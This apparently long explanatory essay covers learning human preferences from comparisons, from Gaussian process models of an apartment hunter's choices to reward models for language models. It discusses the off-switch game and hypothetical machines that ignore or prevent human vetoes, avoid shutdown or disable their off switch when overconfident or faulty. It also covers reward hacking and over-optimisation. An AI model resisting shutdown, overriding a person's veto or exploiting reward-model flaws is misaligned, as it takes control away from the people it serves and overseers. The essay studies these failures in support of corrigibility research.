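A person may not have had a preference before being asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. They took this as a sign that people often construct a preference while answering, and that how they are asked influences the preference they construct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite similar findings. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for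 goods, and in another, the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

Constructed preferences can look very reliable when fitted with a Gaussian process. If an early question makes the apartment hunter think about commuting, she may favour central flats consistently for the rest of the session. The estimated noise will then be low and the posterior narrow, although a different first question might have led her to give opposite answers just as consistently. Asking again on another day, with the questions in a different order, would reveal some of this. The model could also include the order or wording as a feature of the comparison, but that wouldn't establish which version of the question to rely on.

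Her preferences may also rest on false beliefs. Suppose apartment A is worth 1 to her if it is dry and −2 if it is damp, while B is worth 0. She thinks there is a 5% chance of damp, so the expected utility of A is 0.85 and, with s = 1, she chooses it 80% of the time. If the true chance is 60%, the expected utility of A is −0.8 and B is the better choice, but a model trained on her answers will recommend A with growing confidence. The agent can avoid this by telling her about the damp, or by asking her to compare dry and damp apartments and estimating the chance of damp separately.

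Information doesn't help as much with adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what they can get. After years of rejections from landlords in the centre, a renter may sincerely prefer the outskirts. Comparisons from before and after would show that her preference had changed, but not whether she had discovered what suits her or had given up on something she still cares about.

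*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. It argues that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, that a single utility function ignores values that can't be measured on a common scale, and that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

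Comparisons can still be used as evidence even if most of this criticism is right. A doctor would be foolish to ignore a patient's reports of pain, even though satisfying those reports isn't the aim of treatment. Similarly, a system can treat a choice as a sign of what someone values, and give it less weight if the person was misinformed or answered differently last week. Negotiating standards for an assistant would also require people to say which of several proposals they prefer. But using choices as evidence of values requires some account of how values lead to choices, which again requires normative assumptions.

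It also suggests collecting other evidence, especially people's reasons. If the apartment hunter says she chose A to be near her mother, the agent will know to search near her mother's new home if her mother moves. A model that had only her comparisons would keep recommending flats in the same street.

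## How should a system act when it is unsure what someone values?

A letting agent has to recommend something even when the apartment hunter's answers leave her values in doubt. The usual rule is to average over the doubt. If u is one utility function she might have, the expected utility of a decision a under u averages over what might happen, such as whether a flat turns out to be damp. The expected expected utility then averages again, over the posterior on utility functions:

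EEU(a) = ∫ EU_u(a) p(u | comparisons) du.

Abbasnejad adopts this rule for acting on learned utilities. It is simple to apply because, as Boutilier points out, expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, so the agent needs only the posterior mean utility of each outcome. For the apartment that may be damp, if the posterior means are 1 for dry and −2 for damp, a 20% chance of damp gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, however wide the posterior is. When the apartment's condition is certain, the rule picks the option with the highest posterior mean, μ(a).

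### A common scale

Averaging makes sense only if the candidate utility functions share a scale. Suppose there is a 60% chance that f(A) = 1 and f(B) = 0, and a 40% chance that f(A) = 0 and f(B) = 1. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the agent recommends A. Doubling the second function doesn't change the choices it implies, even between gambles, but it raises B's average to 0.8, so the agent recommends B.

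Boutilier (2003) examined when the rule gives sensible decisions despite this problem. According to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), his result is that it does so if the continuity axiom holds and all the candidate functions agree on the best and worst outcomes and give each of these a fixed value. Medical researchers often use death as the shared worst outcome, but apartments have no such obvious endpoint. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) says the medical practice presumes that death is equally bad for everyone.

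The way a system scales the weights on different goals can also change which option it chooses. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales them in two ways, so that they either add up to 1 or form a vector of length 1. Both scalings represent the same preferences, but averages over the possible weights can differ. Suppose a renter is equally likely to care only about location or to care equally about location and space. The average weights are 0.75 and 0.25 under the first convention, and 0.85 and 0.35 under the second. If one flat is 1 unit better for location and another is 2.7 units better for space, the flat with the better location scores higher under the first convention, but the flat with more space scores higher under the second.

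A Gaussian process model puts candidate utility functions on a common scale through its noise assumption and prior. All candidates share the same noise level s, so doubling a function's values produces a different hypothesis that predicts more consistent answers. The prior sets the mean utility and the likely size of differences between options. The common scale makes the average across candidates well defined, but it also gives more influence to candidates under which the person would answer more reliably. That is reasonable only if reliable answers indicate strong preferences.

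### When uncertainty changes the decision

Suppose A and D both have a posterior mean of 1, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for A and 2 for D. The rule treats them as tied. More generally, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that if an agent can learn nothing more about its reward function, replacing its distribution over reward functions with their average doesn't change its behavior.

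The tie breaks if she can leave after a trial period and return to her present home, which has utility 0. D is then worth 1.40 on average, while A is still worth 1.00. D's greater uncertainty becomes an advantage because she can stay if it turns out well and leave if it turns out worse than her present home. An asymmetric loss can favour A instead. If any flat with a utility below −1 leads to a legal dispute that lowers her utility by another 2 units, D has a 16% chance of causing one, and its average value without the trial period falls from 1.00 to 0.68.

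### Assistance games

The trial period helps because she knows something the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a general model of this situation, now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function, but the robot starts with only a prior over it and learns from what the human does. If the human wants coffee, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

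*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates three principles from computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Under these principles, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In the paper's version of the game, the behaviour is a set of pairwise comparisons, and the robot learns from it with a Gaussian process.

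In an assistance game, people also have a reason to teach the robot what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. She makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Two paperclips are worth slightly more to her than one of each, 1.02 against 1.00. But if the robot started with all values of θ equally likely and infers from two paperclips that θ is above 0.5, it will make 90 paperclips, worth only 45.9. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The probit likelihood cannot represent this teaching, because it assumes that she judges each pair only by the two options in it.

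### The off-switch calculation

Suppose a program can sign a lease on behalf of the apartment hunter. Let U be the lease's utility to her, where staying in her present home has utility zero, and let the program's posterior for U be Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The program can sign at once, do nothing, or show her the lease and give her a chance to veto it. The off-switch game has the same structure, with the veto corresponding to a person switching a machine off.

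Signing at once is worth 0.5 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the program waits, she allows the lease when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative, so the result is whichever of U and 0 is larger. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average is

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 0.5 × 0.691 + 1 × 0.352 = 0.698.

The gain of 0.198 comes entirely from the leases she would veto. These make up 31% of the possibilities and would have an average utility of −0.64.

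The conclusion doesn't depend on the bell curve. When U is positive, waiting gives the same result as signing, and when U is negative, waiting gives 0 instead of a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine in this position never does worse by leaving its off switch alone, and does strictly better if it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. A machine with this goal gains from her veto, so nobody has to program obedience separately.

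The result rests on several assumptions:

- The machine's goal really is her utility, and its beliefs about that utility are accurate.
- She knows the sign of U and always acts on it.
- Waiting for her answer costs nothing.
- The machine has no other way to find out about U. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

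The second assumption can fail even for a perfectly rational person if the machine has information she lacks. For example, the machine may know that the rent is about to fall but be unable to tell her, so she would veto the lease based on the old rent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine that acts optimally in such cases will sometimes avoid being switched off. Letting the two communicate never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

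### Mistaken vetoes

People also make mistakes when they know all the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. If the apartment hunter compares the lease with her present home as noisily as she compares other options, the value of waiting becomes

μΦ(μ/τ) + (σ²/τ)φ(μ/τ), with τ = √(σ² + s²).

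This is a special case of a formula that Benavoli and colleagues derive for a Gaussian process posterior. With a mean of 0.5, it gives these values:

| Standard deviation of U | Sign at once | Wait, she never errs | Wait, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The third column illustrates a common objection to the off-switch result: the benefit of waiting vanishes as the machine becomes more certain. With s = 1, waiting is even harmful once the standard deviation falls below about 0.77. A machine that has learned a lot about her will therefore start to ignore or prevent her vetoes.

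If its beliefs are accurate, this is in her interest. At a standard deviation of 0.25, there is only a 2% chance that the lease is bad for her, but a 31% chance that she will veto it. The danger is that the machine may be overconfident. Designers could guard against this by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

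Benavoli and colleagues tested how much the method of computing the posterior matters. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process and gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that used only the most probable utility function, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred to the human. Robots that used Laplace's approximation, expectation propagation or the exact skewed posterior all deferred in some cases and made fairly similar decisions, though the exact posterior came closest to the best decisions. This is good evidence that having some measure of uncertainty matters more than making it exact. But the simulated people were built from the same kind of model that the robots used, so the simulations didn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

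Asking also takes up her time. If looking at a lease lowers her utility by 0.1, the program should still ask when σ = 1 and she never errs, because the gain from asking is 0.198. With s = 1, the gain is only 0.084, so the program should sign without asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalize the machine for sending messages. The machine would then keep asking, but its questions would still take up her time.

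They also show that when someone torn between location and space is forced to choose, a model with a single utility function treats her changing answers as noise. This raises the estimate of s, which makes the machine less likely to wait for her decision. Letting her answer that she can't choose would avoid this.

### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch is needed most when the machine is faulty, which is also when the theorem may not apply. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has turned the minus into a plus. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it will choose that action whatever it learns about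 θ.

The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the human then loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying would be a loss. More learning doesn't help either, because the true reward function isn't among the possibilities the machine considers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a related impossibility theorem for simple reward maximisers whose reward function gives positive scores to states that people consider catastrophic.

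Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed checking the model before trusting it. The machine would obey for a trial period, then act on its own only if it had predicted the human's instructions accurately. Carey's counterexample is a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. Suppose two flats have identical listings but only one has a balcony. A letting program could correctly predict that the renter would choose "the flat in this listing" every time, pass the test, and then sign a lease for the wrong flat.

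Another approach is to make shutdown independent of the learned values. In Carey's example, hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown instruction raises the average result to 0.9, but the machine may avoid the situation in which the instruction works if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it shut down unnecessarily. If it is instead compensated for exactly what it would lose, even a tiny advantage to avoiding the button can lead it to do so. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify, and a machine with no incentive to remove it.

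Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over every other goal, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Economists call such preferences lexicographic. An ordinary Gaussian process utility can't represent them, because it gives each option a single finite number and a large enough gain on one goal can always make up for a loss on another. Programmers would still have to implement the priority correctly, but that is a smaller job than specifying a whole utility function correctly.

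### Doubt that the posterior leaves out

A Gaussian process provides much of what the off-switch argument requires. Its uncertainty is small for flats like those she has compared and close to the prior for unfamiliar ones, so a program would sign routine leases and show her the unusual ones. But the posterior represents uncertainty about f only for a given kernel and list of features. Abbasnejad notes that Bayesian models converge on the truth only if the prior includes it.

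An error in the kernel can change the decision. Suppose the program has learned that f(A) is exactly 0.82, and a new flat lies one true lengthscale away. The correct posterior for the new flat has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.80, so with s = 1 the program should ask, but only narrowly. If it uses a lengthscale twice as long, the mean becomes 0.72 and the standard deviation 0.47, and it signs without asking. Averaging over several plausible lengthscales would reduce this error.

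A missing feature is harder to deal with. Suppose the program's estimate for a flat has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, but features missing from the listing make the true standard deviation 1. The program calculates that waiting for her decision would lower expected utility by 0.15, when it would actually raise it by 0.08. If she vetoes the lease anyway, the program treats the veto as a probable mistake and lowers its estimate only from 0.50 to 0.49. With the correct standard deviation, the same veto would lower the estimate to −0.23. The overconfident program would need about 63 independent vetoes in a row to lower its estimate to zero.

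Designers can allow for missing features by adding a separate random component to each flat's utility, which keeps the standard deviation for a new flat above some minimum. They can estimate the component's size from how differently she responds to flats with similar listings. This works for features that vary from flat to flat, but not for a mistake that affects all her answers in the same way, because the program interprets her vetoes and her comparisons with the same assumptions about human error.

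Recent work on assistance games has to make similar assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the robot a probability for each goal in a given set. In its running example, a person can build one of two shapes with blocks, so the robot would assign zero probability to someone wanting a third shape. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which studies an assistant that helps people build structures in Minecraft without being told the goal, points out that solving such a game requires a model of how people respond to the assistant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) deliberately gives its assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated users in its tests. This is more realistic than testing with a matching model, although the simulated users can still differ from the model only in ways a programmer has thought of.

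When the apartment hunter visits a flat, she responds to everything she notices, including the balcony and the smell of damp that the listing left out. Her veto can therefore correct errors that the program cannot represent, but the program ignores this benefit when it calculates the veto's value. Its designers know that listings are incomplete, so they have good reason to require her approval for every lease, even when the program calculates that asking her is a waste of time.

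## How do the reward models behind language models compare with these methods?

A letting program with a Gaussian process estimates its own uncertainty, though incompletely, but most reward models for language models don't. These networks take a prompt and a response and return a single number, the score. Developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit them to people's comparisons, then train a language model to write responses that score highly.

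### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach for tasks that people can recognise but not easily specify, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A network gave every moment a reward, and the score r of a clip was the sum. The loss for each answer was essentially

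ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))),

which is minus the logarithm of the answer's Bradley-Terry probability. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen clip is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their model never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence.

Meanwhile, a second network, the policy, learned to earn a high predicted reward, and people compared clips of its latest behaviour. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough for the policy to nearly match one trained on the true reward.

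Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of its responses to each prompt, and a network with six billion parameters learned to score responses from these rankings. Finally, the language model itself became the policy. For a prompt x and a response y, reinforcement learning raised the average of

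r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)),

where π is the probability that the new model writes y and π₀ is the probability before this last stage. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one, and β sets the penalty for moving. People preferred the responses of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger.

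Training can also do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the policy with the highest value of this objective is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability therefore depends only on the language model's own probabilities, which developers can fit directly to the comparisons. With β = 0.1, if a model doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, the implied reward difference is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. This gives a 53% probability that people choose the favoured response. A 73% probability would require multiplying the odds between the two responses by e¹⁰, or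 about 22,000.

The cancelled term is again the arbitrary zero point of utility, but here each prompt has its own. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can therefore show which of two answers about mortgages is better, but not whether either is as good as an answer about cooking.

By 2026, developers had several other training signals besides human comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues had already described systems in which a language model makes the comparisons, guided by a rubric that people have written. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) note the growing use of tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems with known answers. Developers also use written principles. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentions a Constitution with hard constraints, which the model must follow even when it considers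 them unethical. Anthropic also employs crowd workers, according to its report on Claude Opus 5, but that doesn't show how much of the training depends on pairwise comparisons.

### What changes and what stays the same

| | Gaussian process model | Typical reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quantity | Utility of an option | Score of a response to a prompt |
| Chance of a choice | Probit or logistic function of the difference | Logistic function of the difference |
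| Similarity between options | A kernel that someone chooses | Features that the network learns |
| Result of training | A posterior over utility functions | One score per response |
| Whose preferences | One person's, or several people's kept apart | Everyone's, pooled |

The size of the data explains part of the change. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts, which means at least 132,000 responses. A covariance matrix for that many responses has over 17 billion entries. Inducing points could make this manageable, but choosing the kernel would still be difficult. Apartments have a size, a rent and a location, so defining a distance between them is easy. Two essays can share almost every word and still differ greatly in quality because one contains a dangerous mistake. A language model has already learned features that pick up many such differences, and a reward model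 can start from these.

The likelihood also changes slightly. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these in with the others, the network overfitted after a single pass through the data. They then processed all the comparisons for a prompt together and divided the loss by the number of comparisons, so each of the 36 counts for 1/36. This works well for finding a single set of scores, but anyone who wanted a posterior from the same data would have to decide how much evidence 36 linked answers provide.

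Pooling treats disagreement between the contractors as noise, as the single-community models did.

### When a linear score is a Gaussian process

The two kinds of model are closer than the table suggests. A typical reward model turns a prompt and response, here written together as x, into a list of d numbers φ(x), called features. The score is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x).

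Suppose the features are fixed and each weight has an independent standard normal prior. The scores of any finite set of responses are then weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so they are jointly Gaussian, which is exactly the definition of a Gaussian process. Their mean is zero. To find the covariance of r(x) and r(x′), we multiply out the two sums and average. The average of w_iw_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, which leaves

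k(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φ_d(x)φ_d(x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

If the weights have prior covariance S instead of the identity, the kernel is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x′).

We can check this with the apartments. If A has the features (1, 0, 0), B has (0, 0, 1) and C has (0.8, 0.6, 0), their dot products reproduce the covariances from the earlier example. After the apartment hunter chooses A over B, with probit noise and s = 1, the posterior mean of the weights is (0.461, 0, −0.461). The expected score of C is 0.8 × 0.461 = 0.369, and the chance that she chooses C over B is 70.5%, both the same as before.

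Ordinary training would not give this result. With a single answer and no prior, the loss keeps falling as w₁ rises and w₃ drops, so the weights have no best value. Adding the penalty ½(w₁² + … + w_d²) fixes this, and the minimum is then the highest point of the Gaussian process posterior. Christiano and colleagues used a similar penalty on their networks. A developer who trains only the last layer with this penalty has completed the first step of Laplace's approximation. The second step, measuring the curvature at the minimum, would provide the uncertainty.

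Training a reward model starts from random weights and ends with a single set of weights. In the standard design that Hong and colleagues describe, the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/(d + 1). This Gaussian only determines where training starts and is not a prior.

The equivalence is exact only while the features stay fixed. Developers often train the whole network, which changes the features and therefore the kernel. This resembles fitting a kernel by marginal likelihood, but with billions of parameters and no averaging over utility functions to discourage overfitting. Others keep the features fixed. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) trained a small network to turn a language model's features into scores. They started with 1,000 comparisons, added artificial ones, and report better results than with full training on artificially generated text.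 Their scoring network has more than one layer, so the equivalence applies only to its last layer.

A linear kernel also behaves differently from the squared exponential one when an option is unlike anything in the data. Suppose a strange apartment has the features (10, 0, 0). After the single answer above, the linear model gives it an expected score of 4.6 with a standard deviation of 8.9, both ten times the values for A. A squared exponential kernel on the same features would give it an expected score of about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A reward model with a linear last layer and no posterior gives the score of 4.6 without the standard deviation.

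### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

A method from robotics falls between Gaussian processes for apartments and reward models for language. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) learned the reward for a robot's movements from comparisons, but kept the posterior. They used probit noise and Laplace's approximation, and chose questions by the same information gain as BALD. They removed the free origin by subtracting k(a, o)k(b, o) from the usual kernel k(a, b), which sets the reward of one reference movement o to zero.

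They tested it with ten people and a robot arm that could hit a golf ball at different speeds and angles. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, which the robot couldn't see. It then asked 15 questions with each of three methods, and five random questions as a test. Afterwards, the robot played the best shot according to each method, and the person rated it from 1 to 9:

| Model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the shot |
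|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen for information | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear in speed and angle | Chosen for information | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than the other two methods on each measure. The linear model could not represent a preference for a target in the middle of the possible speeds and angles, because a linear reward is always highest at the edge. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The test set had only 50 answers. The participants had also written down a score for every target, so their preferences were probably much clearer than most people's opinions about an essay, for example.

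With only two features, 15 answers were enough to learn a lot about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes slow when there are many features, and that someone still has to design the features. They suggest learning the features and the reward together. Reward models for language do this, but usually without a posterior that could be used to choose which questions to ask.

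### Searching for the model's mistakes

A reward model without a posterior can still be very accurate on ordinary responses. Problems arise when a system searches for the highest-scoring responses, because some of them score high only by mistake.

Suppose the true quality of responses follows a standard normal distribution, and the model scores nearly all of them perfectly. But one response in a thousand exploits a flaw, with a score of 5 and a true quality of −5. The model still ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Now a system writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling:

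| Responses written | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −2.0 |

The score keeps improving, but the true quality rises at first and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

In one test by Christiano and colleagues, a program compared clips of the game Pong using the game's true reward, but only at the start of training. The reward model captured just part of the goal, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any. This led to endless rallies that repeated the same moves. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped, since the later ones could lower the reward for such behaviour.

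Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they let the six-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and smaller reward models learned from 90% of these labels. The researchers then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, according to the large model, followed

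R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β depending on the size of the small reward model and its data. (This β is unrelated to the penalty above.) For best-of-n, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, when the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

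Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalising the KL divergence raised the small model's score at a given distance but didn't measurably increase the true reward, so in this experiment it worked like stopping early. The labels contained no random errors, so human inconsistency can't explain the decline. But a small network may be able to imitate a larger network's flaws more easily than it could imitate people, so the exact numbers may not hold for human labels.

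*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same decline even without a separate reward model, in methods like direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 judging quality. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these results well, but a quadratic in d fits them about as well.

### What a posterior mean would do

Part of the gap between score and quality is ordinary regression to the mean. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both Gaussian with mean zero, Gao and colleagues note that the expected quality of a response with score r̂ is

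r̂ × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The best of 1,000 responses has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. This explains why quality falls short of the score, but not why quality would decline as the score rises, because a higher score still means a higher expected quality.

Shrinking the scores can change which response wins only when some scores are less reliable than others. A posterior mean shrinks each score according to the evidence behind it. In the example with the flaw, suppose half of the plausible utility functions assign the strange responses a quality of 5 and the other half assign them −5. The strange responses then have a posterior mean of 0, so they almost never win, and the response chosen from 1,000 has an average quality of about 3.2 instead of −2.0.

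Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a general version in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If the score is the exact posterior mean, any policy that learns about quality only from the comparisons has an average true reward equal to its average score, so raising the average score raises the average true reward by the same amount. This result uses only the posterior's mean, but it requires the correct prior and likelihood. The posterior's spread becomes useful when the prior or likelihood may be wrong, when a bad response does more harm than a good one does good, or when the system can ask another question.

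Their main theorem describes how much improvement M comparisons can support. In a simplified model with independent Gaussian rewards, the improvement over the starting policy grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow with ln M and warn that a larger budget risks over-optimisation. In their theory, a larger budget would be useless but harmless, because the exact posterior mean can't mislead the policy. The harm comes from trained networks that fall short of it.

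Because of the logarithm, extra data brings slow gains. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the theorem's upper limit rises from 3.8 standard deviations of reward with 600 comparisons to 5.2 with 300,000. Experiments over this range used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and ln M explained 99.0%, which was not a significant difference. For the larger reward models without label noise, the square root fitted significantly better. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, at around 95% to 96%.

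### Putting the uncertainty back

The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on a random resample of the answers, and averaged their scores. They also asked people about the clips on which the three models disagreed most. They call this way of choosing questions a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

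An ensemble can also make optimisation more cautious, for example by using the lowest score that any member gives. If three models give a strange response scores of 5, 4 and −3, it is scored −3, so optimisation no longer favours it. The method fails when all the members make the same mistake, which is likely if they were built from the same pretrained network and trained on the same comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which means the exploitation of flaws in a reward model.

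A Bayesian last layer uses the equivalence from earlier. It keeps the features fixed and computes a posterior only for the weights, which needs a d × d matrix. With 4,096 features, this matrix has about 17 million entries, roughly a thousandth as many as a matrix with a row and column for each of 132,000 responses. The strange apartment would again have a standard deviation of 8.9, and a cautious rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean would score it −4.3, well below A at −0.4. But if two responses have the same features, the posterior treats them as equally good with no uncertainty, even if they differ in ways the network doesn't represent.

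Another option is a Gaussian process head, which applies a kernel such as the squared exponential to the features. Scores then return to the average for responses far from the data, as in the mini-golf model. The computation required again grows with the number of responses unless the program uses inducing points. If the network gives a harmful response nearly the same features as a good one, the head will predict a high score for both with little uncertainty.

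The reward model of Hong and colleagues takes as input N example comparisons, called demonstrations, and the two responses it has to compare. It outputs a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability that one response is better. The mean, μ, is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and a second number, τ, measures confidence. During training, a penalty pulls the distribution towards a uniform prior, and the pull weakens as N grows. Demonstrations can change the model's predictions without retraining, much as a new client's first answers change the predictions of models that cover several people.

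On RM-Bench, a test of choices between pairs of responses, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary fixed reward model scored 70.2% without any. The new model's main benefit is that it follows a mixture of preferences better. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the demonstrations and checked whether the model reversed the same share of its choices. With 32 demonstrations, the two shares differed by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 26 for a Bradley-Terry model that also read demonstrations. Without the penalty the difference was 25 points, so the prior accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

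They also used the model's scores to train a small language model in mathematics, which then solved 53.8% of the problems in a standard 500-problem test. It solved 51.4% after training with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with automatic answer checking. A second setting of the penalty gave 50.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the apparent gain may be due to chance.

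It is less clear whether this kind of uncertainty protects against over-optimisation. Hong and colleagues prove that the best value of μ in training stays below 1, which limits overconfidence. However, a policy is trained to produce the response with the highest score, and making all scores more moderate doesn't change which response scores highest. The theorem also gives the best value of τ, which is 2 + N/λ for a constant λ. With λ = 0.1, that is 12 for one demonstration and 642 for 64. The best value of τ is the same when their loss is averaged over conflicting answers to the same question. The training objective thus rewards confidence that depends on the number of demonstrations, not on how familiar the responses are or how consistently people judge them. A trained network may depart from this target, but a Gaussian process is less confident about unfamiliar options by construction.

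The same flexibility means that the model will also follow bad examples. In tests of safety and honesty, Hong and colleagues reversed all the demonstrations to favour the more harmful or dishonest response. With enough reversed demonstrations, the model agreed with the reversed preferences up to 89% of the time. An ordinary reward model can't adapt to a new user this way, but nobody can reverse its preferences with a few dozen examples either.

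## What does a reward model learn when people disagree?

An ordinary reward model has to give each response a single score, even when people disagree about which is better. Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a question about mortgages. A is long and technical, B is short and clear, and C is short and vague. Of the people who compare them, 60% rank them A, B, C. The other 40% dislike long responses and rank them B, C, A. Everyone follows their own ranking in every comparison, and the developer pools all their choices.

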